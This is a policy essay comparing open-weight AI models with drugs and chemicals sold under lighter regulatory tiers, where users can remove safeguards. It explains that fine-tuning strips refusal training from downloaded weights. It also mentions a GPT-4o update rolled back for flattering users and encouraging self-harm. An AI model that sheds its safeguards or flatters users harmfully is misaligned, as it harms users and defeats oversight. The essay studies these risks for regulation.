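# Lighter Rules for Openly Released Products, and What Happens When Users Remove the Safeguards

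## What "open" and "withheld" mean, and why open products get lighter duties

Regulators often set different duties for open products, which anyone may obtain, and withheld products, which the maker supplies only by prescription, under licence or through an online service. Open products often fall into a lighter tier, a legal class with fewer duties than the standard one. An American patient needs a prescription for some medicines but can buy others in a supermarket. Suppliers must keep records when they sell certain chemicals, but not when they sell particular mixtures containing them. European cybersecurity law puts full duties on firms that sell software and few or none on people who give it away. A new candidate for a lighter tier is the open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change.

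Legislators may impose lighter duties on a product because it is open, or because it has a safeguard, a feature built into or around the product to prevent harmful use. These two reasons can conflict, since a person who can get a product freely and work on it in private may be able to remove the safeguard.

American drug law provides an early example of the risk in lighter tiers. In 1988 Congress passed the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, which required suppliers to keep records and report on chemicals used to make illegal drugs. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) wrote in the Federal Register (2003) that the controls worked at first, but that traffickers then got what they needed by buying products exempt from the Act, including chemical mixtures.

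### Three senses of "open"

With medicines and chemicals, "open" means that people can buy the product without anyone's permission. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guide *Small Business Assistance* defines an over-the-counter drug as one that consumers can get without the involvement of a health professional. The FDA's *What criteria must drugs meet to be sold over the counter?* puts the number of these products on the market at more than 300,000. Most of them follow a monograph, a public standard that fixes the ingredients, doses, uses and labels for a whole category of remedies. A product that fits its monograph can go on sale without individual FDA review. This kind of openness is fairly limited, though, because the buyer gets tablets but not the means to make more, each tablet works only once, and the authorities can withdraw unsold stock.

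Software is open when its author publishes the source code, the text that programmers write, under a licence that lets others copy it. *Recital 102*, in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act (as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), describes such a licence as one that lets users freely access, use, modify and redistribute the work. Copies cost nothing, and the author cannot recall them. A programmer can also see what a given line of code does and change it.

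An open-weight model can be copied freely, like open-source software, but is much harder to read. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that most "open" models are released as weights only, without the training code or data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users cannot rebuild a model from scratch without these. The term "open source" therefore usually overstates how much the developer has disclosed. The weights are long lists of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads code, but anyone with the right equipment can change how the model behaves without understanding the individual numbers.

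### What a downloaded model keeps

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units, and a weight is the strength of one connection between two of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a long series of corrections in which an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance when it makes mistakes. The finished weights hold whatever the model has learned. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of these two open-weight models has about 117 billion parameters in a file of roughly 61 gigabytes, and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to produce that file, which anyone can now download.

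Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts to get better drafts, and speakers of a minority language might fine-tune one to write their language properly. Fine-tuning works for nearly any purpose for which someone has examples.

Developers use much the same procedure to build in refusals. They train the model on dangerous requests paired with answers that decline to help, or they reward outputs that decline, until the model reliably refuses a request for bomb-making instructions. This training changes the weights, so its effects are included in the download. So are the effects of keeping dangerous material out of the original training data, as OpenAI did with some hazardous biological knowledge. But the tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned,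 and anyone who downloads them can retrain them. Thinking Machines, the AI company behind the open-weight Inkling models, concludes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard once the weights are public.

A closed model, which users reach only through a service that its developer controls, has further protection around it. Separate programs called filters screen what users type and what the model returns. The developer can also watch for patterns of misuse, check who its customers are, ban accounts and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a withdrawal, that of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's closed models. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old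 version. It cannot do this with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

None of these hosted safeguards comes with the download by default. A developer can publish a filter next to the weights, but a user can leave it switched off. OpenAI tells businesses that they may need to add their own protections to match those in its hosted products. This advice helps businesses that want to be careful, but it doesn't stop a user who wants to run the model without protections. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise says that a developer can update filters, revoke access or shut the system down only until the model is downloaded.

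Others still have some control over how open-weight models are used. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) observes that many people run these models on rented servers, and that companies specialising in hosting them know which models their customers use. Those companies could do some monitoring. Sites that distribute models can also remove harmful versions, though this will deter casual users more than determined ones. Licence terms give even less control, because standard open-source licences leave little room for limits on use, and a developer that writes its own limits may be unable to enforce them.

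Users can also get around the safeguards on closed models. They get past refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, which customers can use to weaken the safeguards. However, the provider still holds the weights and can end the customer's access.

### Four reasons for a lighter tier

The case for lighter duties often starts from the point that when nobody sells a product, there may be no firm able to pay for compliance. The European Commission explains that the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, covers open-source software only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. While that law was still being negotiated, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, argued in *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act*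 that even large software foundations employ no compliance staff. A manufacturer pays for such staff out of sales, but a foundation that gives its code away has no equivalent income. EU legislators drew a similar line for AI. Under the European Commission's text of *Recital 103*, a component generally loses the open-source exceptions once its provider charges for it or makes money from it in other ways, such as selling technical support. This reasoning fits volunteers and university groups well, but it fits OpenAI and Meta rather badly, since both have given model weights away while earning plenty elsewhere.

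Open products also get lighter duties because anyone can examine them, so the state has less need to make their makers file documents. In Recital 102, EU legislators treat a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks and be built into many products) as highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. *Recital 104* therefore excuses such models from some transparency duties. Their makers must still summarise the training content and have a copyright policy, because published weights reveal little about the training data. Kapoor and colleagues similarly note that outside researchers with the weights can test a model for bias, but need the data to find out where the bias came from.

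Supporters of lighter duties also argue that open products benefit the public widely. Bengio and colleagues report that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and open weights let people without that kind of money study and adapt one. A hospital, for example, can run the model on its own machines and keep patient records in the building. There are few hard numbers on these benefits. Özcan and colleagues cite an econometric study that expects open-source software to contribute about 2.2 percent of national output in the long run, but they concede that they infer the value of open-weight models from neighbouring fields.

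The remaining reason for lighter duties is that a built-in safeguard lowers the danger. By the FDA's general criteria, nonprescription drugs have a low potential for misuse and abuse. The American rule on chemical mixtures, in the eCFR's *Exemption of chemical mixtures; application*, is stricter and more explicit. The DEA may exempt a mixture only if its formulation keeps people from easily using it to make illegal drugs and nobody can readily recover the controlled chemical from it. That amounts to a legal test of tamper resistance, which is the effort, skill or money needed to remove a safeguard. Applicants must also accept that the DEA can end the exemption later.

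Safeguard removal, a change made after release that disables a safeguard, defeats this argument from built-in safety. If a trafficker can easily extract the controlled chemical from the mixture, the mixture deserves no lighter treatment than the chemical. The other arguments mostly survive. A volunteer still has no revenue after someone tampers with their code. Researchers can still inspect the original model, although their findings may not hold for altered copies, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The public benefit also remains, but it must now be weighed against a larger harm, and the two are hard to separate because the same freedom that lets people adapt a model lets them remove its safeguards.

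The EU legislators' stated grounds for the exceptions for open-weight models are transparency, innovation and the absence of a sale, not refusal training. Proof that fine-tuning removes refusals therefore does not by itself refute their case, but it does change the estimate of danger. Recital 104 deals with danger separately, providing that openness is not a sufficient reason to exempt a model that poses systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm. A legislator who did rely on refusal training would have to reassess the model as if that safeguard were gone, and could keep the lighter tier if the model proved harmless without it.

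### Marginal risk and substitution

How much harm a stripped model adds depends on what people could already do without it. This added harm is called the marginal risk of the release. If a hardware shop starts selling bolt cutters, bicycle theft will hardly change in a town where five shops already stock them, but it might rise noticeably in a town with none. Kapoor and colleagues compare open-weight models with closed models and older technology, such as web search. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, from scams to biological weapons, and found that past studies had mostly failed to measure marginal risk. More than two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still finds that most evaluations make no systematic comparison of this kind.

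Some developers try to estimate how much a release would add to what open models can already do. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned a version of it for harmful biological work and compared its results with those of existing open models. On most of the tests, at least one existing model scored close to the fine-tuned version without any such fine-tuning. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Thinking Machines reasoned similarly about Inkling.

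How much an open model adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical know-how in biology. It adds little to what other open models offer, but unlike the closed model, it lets people use nearly the same skill without filters or monitoring, a difference the score doesn't measure.

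Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions to risk can also accumulate. In a hypothetical series of twenty releases, each raising the risk by 2 percent over the one before, a regulator might reasonably approve every release, and the total risk would still end up almost 50 percent higher.

Substitution happens when one product becomes harder to misuse and users switch to another. If every shop in town locks up its bolt cutters, some thieves will buy angle grinders. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a similar case in AI, where several developers restrict their models, one releases an equally capable model without restrictions, and malicious users switch to that one. Duties that bind only some developers may achieve little, because the danger depends on the least protected model that is good enough for the job. The traffickers of the 1980s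 and 1990s found their substitute in the lighter tier itself, in mixtures that the law had left alone.

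## Combination medicines placed in a lighter drug schedule

American law sorts medicines into tiers by two separate tests. The first determines whether a medicine needs a prescription. Under the Durham-Humphrey Amendment of 1951, a medicine needs one if its toxicity, its other possible harms or the way people have to use it makes it unsafe without a licensed practitioner's supervision. Other medicines can be sold over the counter. The test mainly protects honest users, who might take the wrong dose or mistake a serious illness for a minor one.

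The second test is about misuse. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules by their potential for abuse, their accepted medical uses and how dependent people become on them. Everyone who makes, ships or dispenses a scheduled medicine must register with the DEA and keep inventories. The remaining duties get lighter from Schedule I to Schedule V.

| Schedule | Which drugs | Main rules |
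|---|---|---|
| I | No accepted medical use (heroin) | Research only, under production quotas |
| II | Medical use but high potential for abuse (morphine, oxycodone) | No refills; telephone prescriptions only in emergencies; special order forms for shipments; production quotas; vaults or safes for makers and distributors |
| III | Lower potential for abuse (hydrocodone combination products until 2014) | Up to five refills in six months; telephone prescriptions allowed; no special order forms |
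| IV | Lower still (tramadol) | Much the same as Schedule III |
| V | Lowest (diphenoxylate with atropine) | Refills as the prescriber allows; pharmacists may sell a few products without a prescription where state law permits |

### Diphenoxylate and the ingredient that deters

A drug's schedule can depend on what the maker mixes with it. Diphenoxylate, a treatment for diarrhoea, is an opioid that in large doses acts rather like codeine. On its own it is in Schedule II, alongside morphine, but a tablet with no more than 2.5 milligrams of diphenoxylate and at least 25 micrograms of atropine is in the lighter Schedule V.

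Atropine has little effect on a patient who takes the normal dose. Someone who swallows a handful of tablets for the opioid effect also gets a dry mouth, blurred vision and a racing heart, and manufacturers include atropine to deter this misuse. The federal rule sets a maximum for diphenoxylate and a minimum for atropine, so a product without atropine would not qualify for the lighter schedule.

The combination, best known under the brand name Lomotil, still requires a prescription and remains in Schedule V. The atropine may not be the only reason it has stayed there. Each tablet contains very little opioid, and people looking for an opioid have usually had better options.

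### Why hydrocodone combinations were in Schedule III

Hydrocodone is an opioid that relieves pain and suppresses coughs. In 1970, Congress put it in Schedule II but put products that combined it with certain other drugs in Schedule III. The best known was Vicodin, which contains hydrocodone and acetaminophen (paracetamol), a household painkiller.

The DEA's final rule on hydrocodone, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2014), describes the conditions for this lighter tier. A tablet could contain up to 15 milligrams of hydrocodone if it also contained another active, non-narcotic ingredient in "recognized therapeutic amounts". The second ingredient therefore had to work as a medicine, but it didn't have to discourage people from taking too much. Acetaminophen doesn't obviously do so. An overdose of it can destroy the liver, but the damage appears too late to spoil the opioid's effect, so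 adding acetaminophen made misuse more dangerous without making it much less attractive.

The exception covered every hydrocodone medicine on the American market until March 2014, when a company launched a long-acting capsule containing only hydrocodone. Before then, all of these medicines were combination products in Schedule III, and the stricter schedule that Congress had chosen for hydrocodone applied to almost nothing but the bulk ingredient. Pharmacies filled nearly 137 million prescriptions for the combination products in 2013, more than for any other opioid.

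### The evidence of misuse

In its proposal to move the combinations to Schedule II, the DEA (2014) compared them with oxycodone, a similar opioid that was in Schedule II in every form, including mixtures with acetaminophen. Hydrocodone looked worse on some measures. By 2012, about 25.6 million Americans had at some time used hydrocodone combinations for non-medical purposes, against 16 million for oxycodone. Among high school seniors, 7.5 percent had misused Vicodin in the past year and 4.3 percent had misused OxyContin, a long-acting brand of oxycodone. That gap existed before 2010, when OxyContin's maker made the tablets harder to crush. Oxycodone looked worse on other measures. It was involved in 151,218 emergency visits for non-medical use in 2011, against 82,479 for the hydrocodone products, and was associated with nearly twice as many deaths in Florida in 2012.

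These totals are a poor guide to the risk of a single tablet, because doctors prescribed so much more hydrocodone. Some opponents of the move argued that hydrocodone combinations had lower abuse ratios than oxycodone combinations. The DEA replied that the data showed a similar potential for abuse in both, and that the Act did not require the hydrocodone products to be more dangerous or more abused than oxycodone. The Department of Health and Human Services also treated the volume of prescriptions as one cause of the potential for abuse. That seems reasonable for a law meant to protect the public, though it means a product can stop qualifying for a lighter schedule simply because it sells well.

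Laboratory studies give more direct evidence of whether the added ingredient helped. In clinical studies, hydrocodone combinations resembled morphine in their physical effects and in how much volunteers liked them. Hydrocodone with acetaminophen also had similar effects to oxycodone with acetaminophen at matched doses. Some commenters on the proposal said that the acetaminophen would reduce abuse. The DEA answered with the survey, poison-centre and treatment data, which showed that people abused the products at high rates anyway.

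The main difference between the diphenoxylate and hydrocodone combinations is the purpose of the added ingredient. Regulators kept the lighter schedule for diphenoxylate, where the ingredient was added to deter misuse and apparently continued to do so, but withdrew it for hydrocodone, where the ingredient was only another medicine. These are only two products, and the lighter schedule for hydrocodone combinations lasted more than forty years before the DEA ended it.

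### Fifteen years of review

The review began when a physician petitioned for the stricter schedule in 1999, according to a DEA press release (2014). The DEA asked the health department for a scientific evaluation in 2004, and in 2008 the department recommended leaving the products in Schedule III. The DEA asked for another evaluation in 2009, and in 2012 Congress ordered the FDA to hold a public meeting on the rescheduling. The FDA's advisers voted 19 to 10 for Schedule II in January 2013, and the department recommended the same change that December.

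Of 573 public comments on the proposal, 52 percent supported it and 41 percent opposed it. Of the 35 people who said they took the medicines, 32 were opposed. Patients worried about extra appointments and about finding someone allowed to prescribe a Schedule II drug. Others suggested compromises, such as keeping prescriptions of 30 tablets or fewer in Schedule III. The DEA said it could not do this because, once it found that the products met the criteria for Schedule II, the Act required all the Schedule II duties, and the agency could not consider the economic cost.

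The DEA published the final rule on August 22, 2014, and it took effect 45 days later, on October 6. Registered firms held the whole legal supply, so the new duties applied to existing stock as well as new production. The firms had a short grace period for relabelling.

### What happened to prescribing and misuse

Prescriptions for hydrocodone combinations fell by 22 percent after the DEA rescheduled them, and the number of tablets fell by 16 percent, or 1.1 billion. Christopher Jones of the health department and his associates calculated this from a database of nearly 80 percent of the prescriptions that American pharmacies filled, covering the three years before the change and the year after it. The Hospitalist reported their results in *DEA's rescheduling of hydrocodone tied to declines in prescribing* (2016). Refills accounted for 74 percent of the decline, so much of the effect came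 from the procedural rule on refills. The average prescription also got larger. Some pharmacists and physicians had predicted this, telling the DEA that doctors would prescribe more tablets at a time to keep patients from running out. A study of 9.2 million insured adults, *Decline in opioid prescribing after federal rescheduling of hydrocodone products*, found a similar fall of 26 percent between June 2013 and June 2015.

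It is less clear that Americans took fewer opioids overall. Jones and his associates found that prescriptions for other combination opioids rose by about 5 percent, far too little to offset the fall. But Walley points out in *More Restrictive DEA Scheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products* (2016) that their comparison left out opioids sold on their own. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues looked at weekly prescription data from 2007 to 2017 and at close competitors of the restricted drugs. They found no statistically detectable short-run reduction in total opioid prescriptions. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Tighter Regulation Lowers Targeted, but Not Overall, Opioid Use* (2020), makes the stronger claim that the restrictions had no impact on the total. The weaker wording is safer because a modest fall could be hard to detect in data like these.

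Studies found some of the same switching among cancer patients, who have an obvious medical need. *Effects of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pain Management Practices Among Older Breast Cancer Patients* found that the share using hydrocodone fell from about 55 percent to nearly 40 percent, while the share using other opioids rose from about 43 to 50 percent. But *Impact of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pharmaceutical Pain Management in End-of-Life Lung Cancer Patients* found no significant immediate shift, only a steady decline in opioid use over the whole period.

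Evidence on misuse itself is more limited. Texas poison centres recorded 1,567 hydrocodone exposures in the six months before the rescheduling and 1,135 in the six months after. Codeine exposures rose from 189 to 522, which offset about three-quarters of the fall. Nationally, the number of people misusing hydrocodone combinations fell from 7.2 million in 2015 to about 5.5 million in 2018, but new federal guidelines in 2016 also discouraged opioid prescriptions, so the decline can't be attributed to the rescheduling alone.

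Some buyers may have turned to illegal sellers. In *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids on buying through online illicit marketplaces* (2018), Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues tracked sales on 31 "cryptomarkets", anonymous websites that trade mostly illegal goods, from September 2013 to July 2016. By the end, prescription opioids made up 13.7 percent of drug sales by American vendors, compared with the 6.7 percent projected from the trend before the rescheduling. Sales of other prescription drugs did not rise comparably, nor did sales of prescription opioids by vendors abroad. Fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, went from the least bought of the four main products to the second most bought.

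The comparison groups make this fairly good evidence that something changed for American prescription opioids in particular. The evidence about the size of the change is weaker, because Martin and colleagues estimated sales from customer reviews, could measure market shares but not absolute quantities, and had about a year of earlier data to project from. Hydrocodone's share of the opioid sales also didn't clearly rise. Still, the results fit the prescription studies, in which tighter rules on one product reduced its use and pushed some users towards other products.

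### Cold medicines that resist conversion

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in many cold medicines, can also be used to make methamphetamine illegally. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, signed in March 2006, keeps these medicines on sale without a prescription but makes them harder to buy in bulk. The DEA's *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* added the Act's daily and 30-day purchase limits to federal regulations, along with record-keeping requirements for most sales. Shops must keep the products behind the counter and check the buyer's identification.

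Two companies then developed versions that were meant to be much harder to convert into methamphetamine. Westport made Zephrex-D, and Acura made Nexafed. Westport asked the DEA to exempt Zephrex-D from the sales rules because of its built-in protection. The journalist Jonah Engle (2013) reports that the agency refused. It welcomed such products in general, but said that people could still use Zephrex-D to make methamphetamine, so it did not meet the criteria for an exemption. According to The Tan Sheet's *Tamper-Resistant Pseudoephedrine Sparks Pharmacies' Interest* (2013), the DEA also said that Westport should not call the product extraction-proof.

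Jason Grellner, a Missouri campaigner for tighter pseudoephedrine laws, told Engle that the usual federal controls apply if anyone can recover any of the drug, however impractical the process. This standard is stricter than the one for exempt chemical mixtures, which depends on whether recovery is easy. Under the stricter standard, a company gains little legally by making misuse much harder but not impossible. Grellner still thought the DEA's caution was sensible, because methamphetamine makers had already adapted to the purchase limits by switching to a method that needed less pseudoephedrine.

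By 2013, more than 70 cities and counties, mostly in Missouri, had required prescriptions for pseudoephedrine, but Franklin and Jefferson Counties exempted tamper-resistant products. The trade association for makers of over-the-counter medicines opposed such exemptions at the state level. Its representative told a West Virginia hearing that an exemption would create a "government-sponsored monopoly". That objection has some force when only two small companies have the technology, although it also came from the companies with the most sales to lose.

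Pharmacies changed what they sold without waiting for an exemption. HBW Insight (2014), a trade publication, reports that the CVS chain made Zephrex-D its only single-ingredient pseudoephedrine product in more than 90 stores in and around West Virginia. The same stores still sold conventional cold remedies that combined pseudoephedrine with other drugs, so a determined buyer could choose one of those instead.

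### Open sale on condition that a safeguard works

In December 2024 the FDA created a different kind of lighter tier with its rule *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024), which covers medicines that consumers could not choose or use properly with a label alone. A company may sell such a medicine without a prescription if it adds a condition that ensures people choose it correctly, use it correctly, or both. For example, a buyer might have to answer health questions in an app that blocks the sale if the answers show the drug is unsuitable.

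The FDA approves the condition together with the drug, and the company has to keep it working and report failures. If the company sells the drug without applying the condition as approved, the product is legally misbranded and the sale is unlawful. The same medicine can also stay on the market as a prescription product, so a person who doesn't qualify through the app can still see a doctor. Unlike the atropine in a diphenoxylate tablet, a questionnaire remains under the company's control, so the company can correct it for future buyers if people learn to cheat, but it has no effect on tablets already sold.

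The FDA (2025) postponed the rule's effective date, eventually to May 27, 2025, under a government-wide freeze on new regulations. As of April 2026, the agency had apparently approved no product under the rule, so there was no record yet of how well such a condition works in ordinary shops and homes.

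## OxyContin made harder to crush

In August 2010 Purdue Pharma, an American drug company, built a safeguard into its opioid painkiller OxyContin by replacing the original tablet with one that was much harder to crush. People misused OxyContin less afterwards, but deaths from heroin rose steeply. Researchers have studied the change for more than a decade and still disagree about how much of that rise the new tablet caused.

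### The original pill and its replacement

Purdue introduced OxyContin in 1996. Each tablet releases oxycodone, a Schedule II opioid, over twelve hours, so it has to contain a lot of the drug. Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, report 10 to 80 milligrams of oxycodone per tablet, compared with 2.5 to 10 in Percocet, which combines oxycodone with acetaminophen. Crushing an OxyContin tablet disabled the slow release, so the full dose acted at once.

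The FDA at first saw OxyContin's slow release as a kind of safeguard that would make the drug less attractive to people looking for a high, according to Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*. The original label wrongly said that the drug had a lower potential for abuse, and Purdue built its marketing on that claim. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to misleading users about the risk of addiction and agreed to a $600 million settlement. OxyContin sales still exceeded $3 billion in 2010.

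The FDA approved the new version of OxyContin in April 2010. It contained the same drug, but the tablet resisted breaking and turned gummy instead of powdery under force. Purdue shipped its last old tablets on August 5 and only new ones from August 9, with no public notice or change in price. No other company could legally make the old version, so its share of OxyContin prescriptions fell to 7.4 percent in January 2011 and 0.6 percent that December. This makes the change an unusually clear test of a safeguard, because people could not keep buying the unprotected product.

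### A label, but no lighter duties

In April 2013 OxyContin became the first drug to receive the FDA's official "abuse-deterrent" designation. Two years later the agency set out what other makers must show to get similar wording on their labels. The FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015) describes four categories of evidence:

- Laboratory staff try to defeat the tablet's protection and record how much effort it takes.
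- Researchers measure how manipulation changes the speed at which the drug enters the body.
- Volunteers take the drug in clinical studies and rate how much they like it.
- Once the product is on sale, the maker studies whether abuse, addiction, overdoses and deaths have actually fallen.

A maker normally needs the first three kinds of study before approval. The guidance sets no fixed passing score, because the FDA compares each product with what is already on the market. A tablet that is easier to defeat than an approved rival may not qualify for the label. The label must also state that abuse is still possible, and the FDA may require changes if users learn to overcome the protection or move to riskier ways of taking the drug. The agency conceded that no technology had yet proved able to deter the most common form of abuse, swallowing several intact tablets.

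Purdue's safeguard earned OxyContin only this label, and the drug stayed in Schedule II with all the duties of that schedule. The guidance covers only evidence and labelling, and refers companies elsewhere for the assessment of abuse potential under the Controlled Substances Act. Diphenoxylate tablets, by contrast, qualify for Schedule V only if they contain atropine.

The label may still have been worth money, since Evans and colleagues report that five states had required insurers to cover abuse-deterrent drugs and that legislators in 15 others had proposed similar laws. But because the strict duties stayed in force, the OxyContin case shows only how much the safeguard added to them, not what happens when a safeguard replaces them. The setting was also more favourable than a lighter tier would have been.

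### Less misuse and more heroin deaths

In the main national household survey on drug use, misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014. Over the same years, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. Heroin is an illegal opioid with similar effects, and its price had fallen from more than $3,000 per pure gram in 1981 to less than $500 in 2012. Alpert and colleagues cite a small survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment. A third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and most of those had switched to heroin. Only 3 percent of the respondents had stopped misusing drugs altogether.

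The two trends could have turned together by coincidence, since states were tightening their opioid policies in other ways at the time. Alpert and colleagues therefore compared states. If the new tablet pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where the most people had misused the old one. Between 2004 and 2009, the yearly rate of misuse ranged from 0.26 percent of people in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. In simplified form, their model is:

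deaths(s, t) = a(s) + g(t) + d(t) × earlier misuse(s) + error

Here deaths(s, t) is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state s in year t. The term a(s) accounts for lasting differences between states, and g(t) accounts for changes that affect the whole country. The term d(t) is the number of extra deaths per 100,000 people in year t, relative to 2009, associated with each additional percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse. It stayed close to zero until 2010 and then climbed.

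Using a related model, Alpert and colleagues calculated that each percentage-point fall in OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000. (Misuse rates in Illinois and Rhode Island differed by less than a point, so the real differences between states were smaller.) Applied to the whole country, the estimates imply that the new tablet caused up to 80 percent of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Total overdose deaths did not detectably change.

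The result held without Florida, where the authorities were closing clinics that sold opioids freely, and after accounting for state databases that track prescriptions. Stronger evidence is that earlier misuse of OxyContin predicted the growth in heroin deaths, while earlier misuse of painkillers in general did not. A general crackdown on opioids would not easily produce that pattern.

Evans and colleagues looked for the month when each trend changed. For each possible month from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011, they fitted one curve to the data before it and another to the data after it, then picked the month with the clearest break. Oxycodone prescriptions in a large insurance database stopped climbing in August 2010, the month of the switch. Heroin deaths turned upwards in September. None of seven other opioids showed a significant downward break in that quarter. Two noisier series,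 for recreational use of painkillers and for heroin poisonings, turned at about the same time, but those breaks were not statistically significant.

They also added heroin and other opioid deaths together and concluded that each opioid death prevented had been replaced by a heroin death. The evidence for exact replacement is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because their national test found no break in the combined death rate but could have missed a modest fall. In states where both oxycodone use and heroin deaths had been high before 2010, growth in combined deaths did not slow after the switch. It did slow in the other states, most clearly where oxycodone use had been high but heroin deaths low. The new tablet may well have saved lives, at least for a time, where heroin was hard to find.

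### How misuse can fall without fewer deaths

Although far more people misused painkillers than used heroin, a large fall in misuse could leave total deaths unchanged if a minority of those who stopped switched to heroin, which is much more dangerous per user. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15 percent of people who misuse painkillers die of an opioid overdose in a given year, compared with 0.5 percent of heroin users. At those rates, if 10,000 people stop misusing painkillers, about 15 fewer of them will die each year, but if 3,000 of them take up heroin, about 15 will die from that instead. These are rough averages, and people who crushed OxyContin probably ran higher risks than the typical painkiller misuser.

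The safeguard also addressed only some of the ways people were harmed. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* notes that when Canadians debated whether to make such tablets compulsory, the evidence suggested that the tablets reduced snorting and injection. But most opioid-related deaths in Canada did not involve people snorting, smoking or injecting drugs made to be swallowed, so even a perfect barrier against crushing would not have prevented them.

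### Fentanyl and the longer run

Supporters of the new tablet could reasonably hope that deaths would eventually fall because fewer new users would start on OxyContin, even though people already dependent on opioids might switch to heroin. Evans and colleagues expected this benefit to be small, and roughly calculated that it would prevent 120 deaths a year.

*The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) extended the comparison of states to 2017 and found that the harm had grown. From 2013 onwards, deaths involving synthetic opioids, mainly illegally made fentanyl, rose much faster in states with more OxyContin misuse before 2010. Cocaine deaths followed a similar pattern, almost entirely because of deaths that also involved synthetic opioids. By 2017, a state whose earlier misuse rate was 0.23 percentage points (one standard deviation)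 higher than another's had about 4.7 more overdose deaths of all kinds per 100,000 people as a result of the reformulation.

Powell and Pacula think that the illegal market itself changed. People who could no longer get a crushable pill from a pharmacy bought from dealers, and the larger market gave suppliers a reason to cut their heroin with fentanyl, which is cheap and very strong. Fentanyl then got into cocaine, so it may have reached people who had never misused a painkiller. If they are right, the switch to illegal drugs also made those drugs more dangerous.

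They estimate that the new tablet raised the national overdose death rate by 1.7 per 100,000 people in 2013, an increase of 14 percent, and by 11.6 in 2017, more than doubling it. I put much less weight on these national figures than on the differences between states.

The national calculation compares the real United States with a hypothetical one in which nobody had misused OxyContin before 2010, though no state had a misuse rate close to zero. The method also assumes that deaths would have followed parallel trends across states if the tablet had not changed. If fentanyl suppliers reached the high-misuse states first for unrelated reasons, the calculation would wrongly attribute the resulting deaths to the new tablet as well.

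### A survey that points the other way

Wolff, Dowd and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of the abuse-deterrent reformulation of extended-release OxyContin*, compared individuals instead of states. They used national household survey data from 2005 to 2014 on 81,400 adults who had misused a prescription painkiller before the switch. Some had misused OxyContin and the rest only other painkillers. After the switch, the odds of misusing painkillers fell by about 21 percent in the OxyContin group relative to the others, and the odds of starting heroin fell by about 58 percent. They found no significant change in heroin use overall, in heroin addiction or in painkiller addiction.

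This is hard to reconcile with a large move from OxyContin to heroin, but there are possible explanations. A household survey tends to miss people who are homeless or in jail, and it excludes people who have died. Some of the OxyContin users most likely to try heroin may have done so before 2010, so they would not count as starting later. The comparison group may also have bought more heroin as the illegal market grew, which would hide part of the effect.

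The death records are the better evidence on deaths because they cover the whole country and show a sharp turn around the time the harder-to-crush version came out. But the survey gives a reason to doubt that the typical person who misused OxyContin went on to heroin. A fairly small group that is hard to survey could account for much of the rise in deaths.

### The switch to Opana ER

Some users switched to another prescription drug first. Opana ER, a slow-release opioid that the drug company Endo had sold since 2006, came in similarly large doses and had no comparable protection against crushing. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) tracked shipments of both brands. In the 18 months after the OxyContin switch, use of Opana ER roughly doubled, and the increase equalled about 41 percent of the fall in OxyContin. The increase nearly matched the fall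 in Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan, but equalled only about 3 percent of it in New Hampshire, Maine and Hawaii.

Graham and colleagues found no similar move to hydrocodone, even though hydrocodone combination products were still in the less restrictive Schedule III. Users apparently wanted the closest match to the old OxyContin more than the product with the fewest legal controls. But not all of the switching involved misuse, and Endo's sales staff were already targeting doctors who prescribed a lot of OxyContin.

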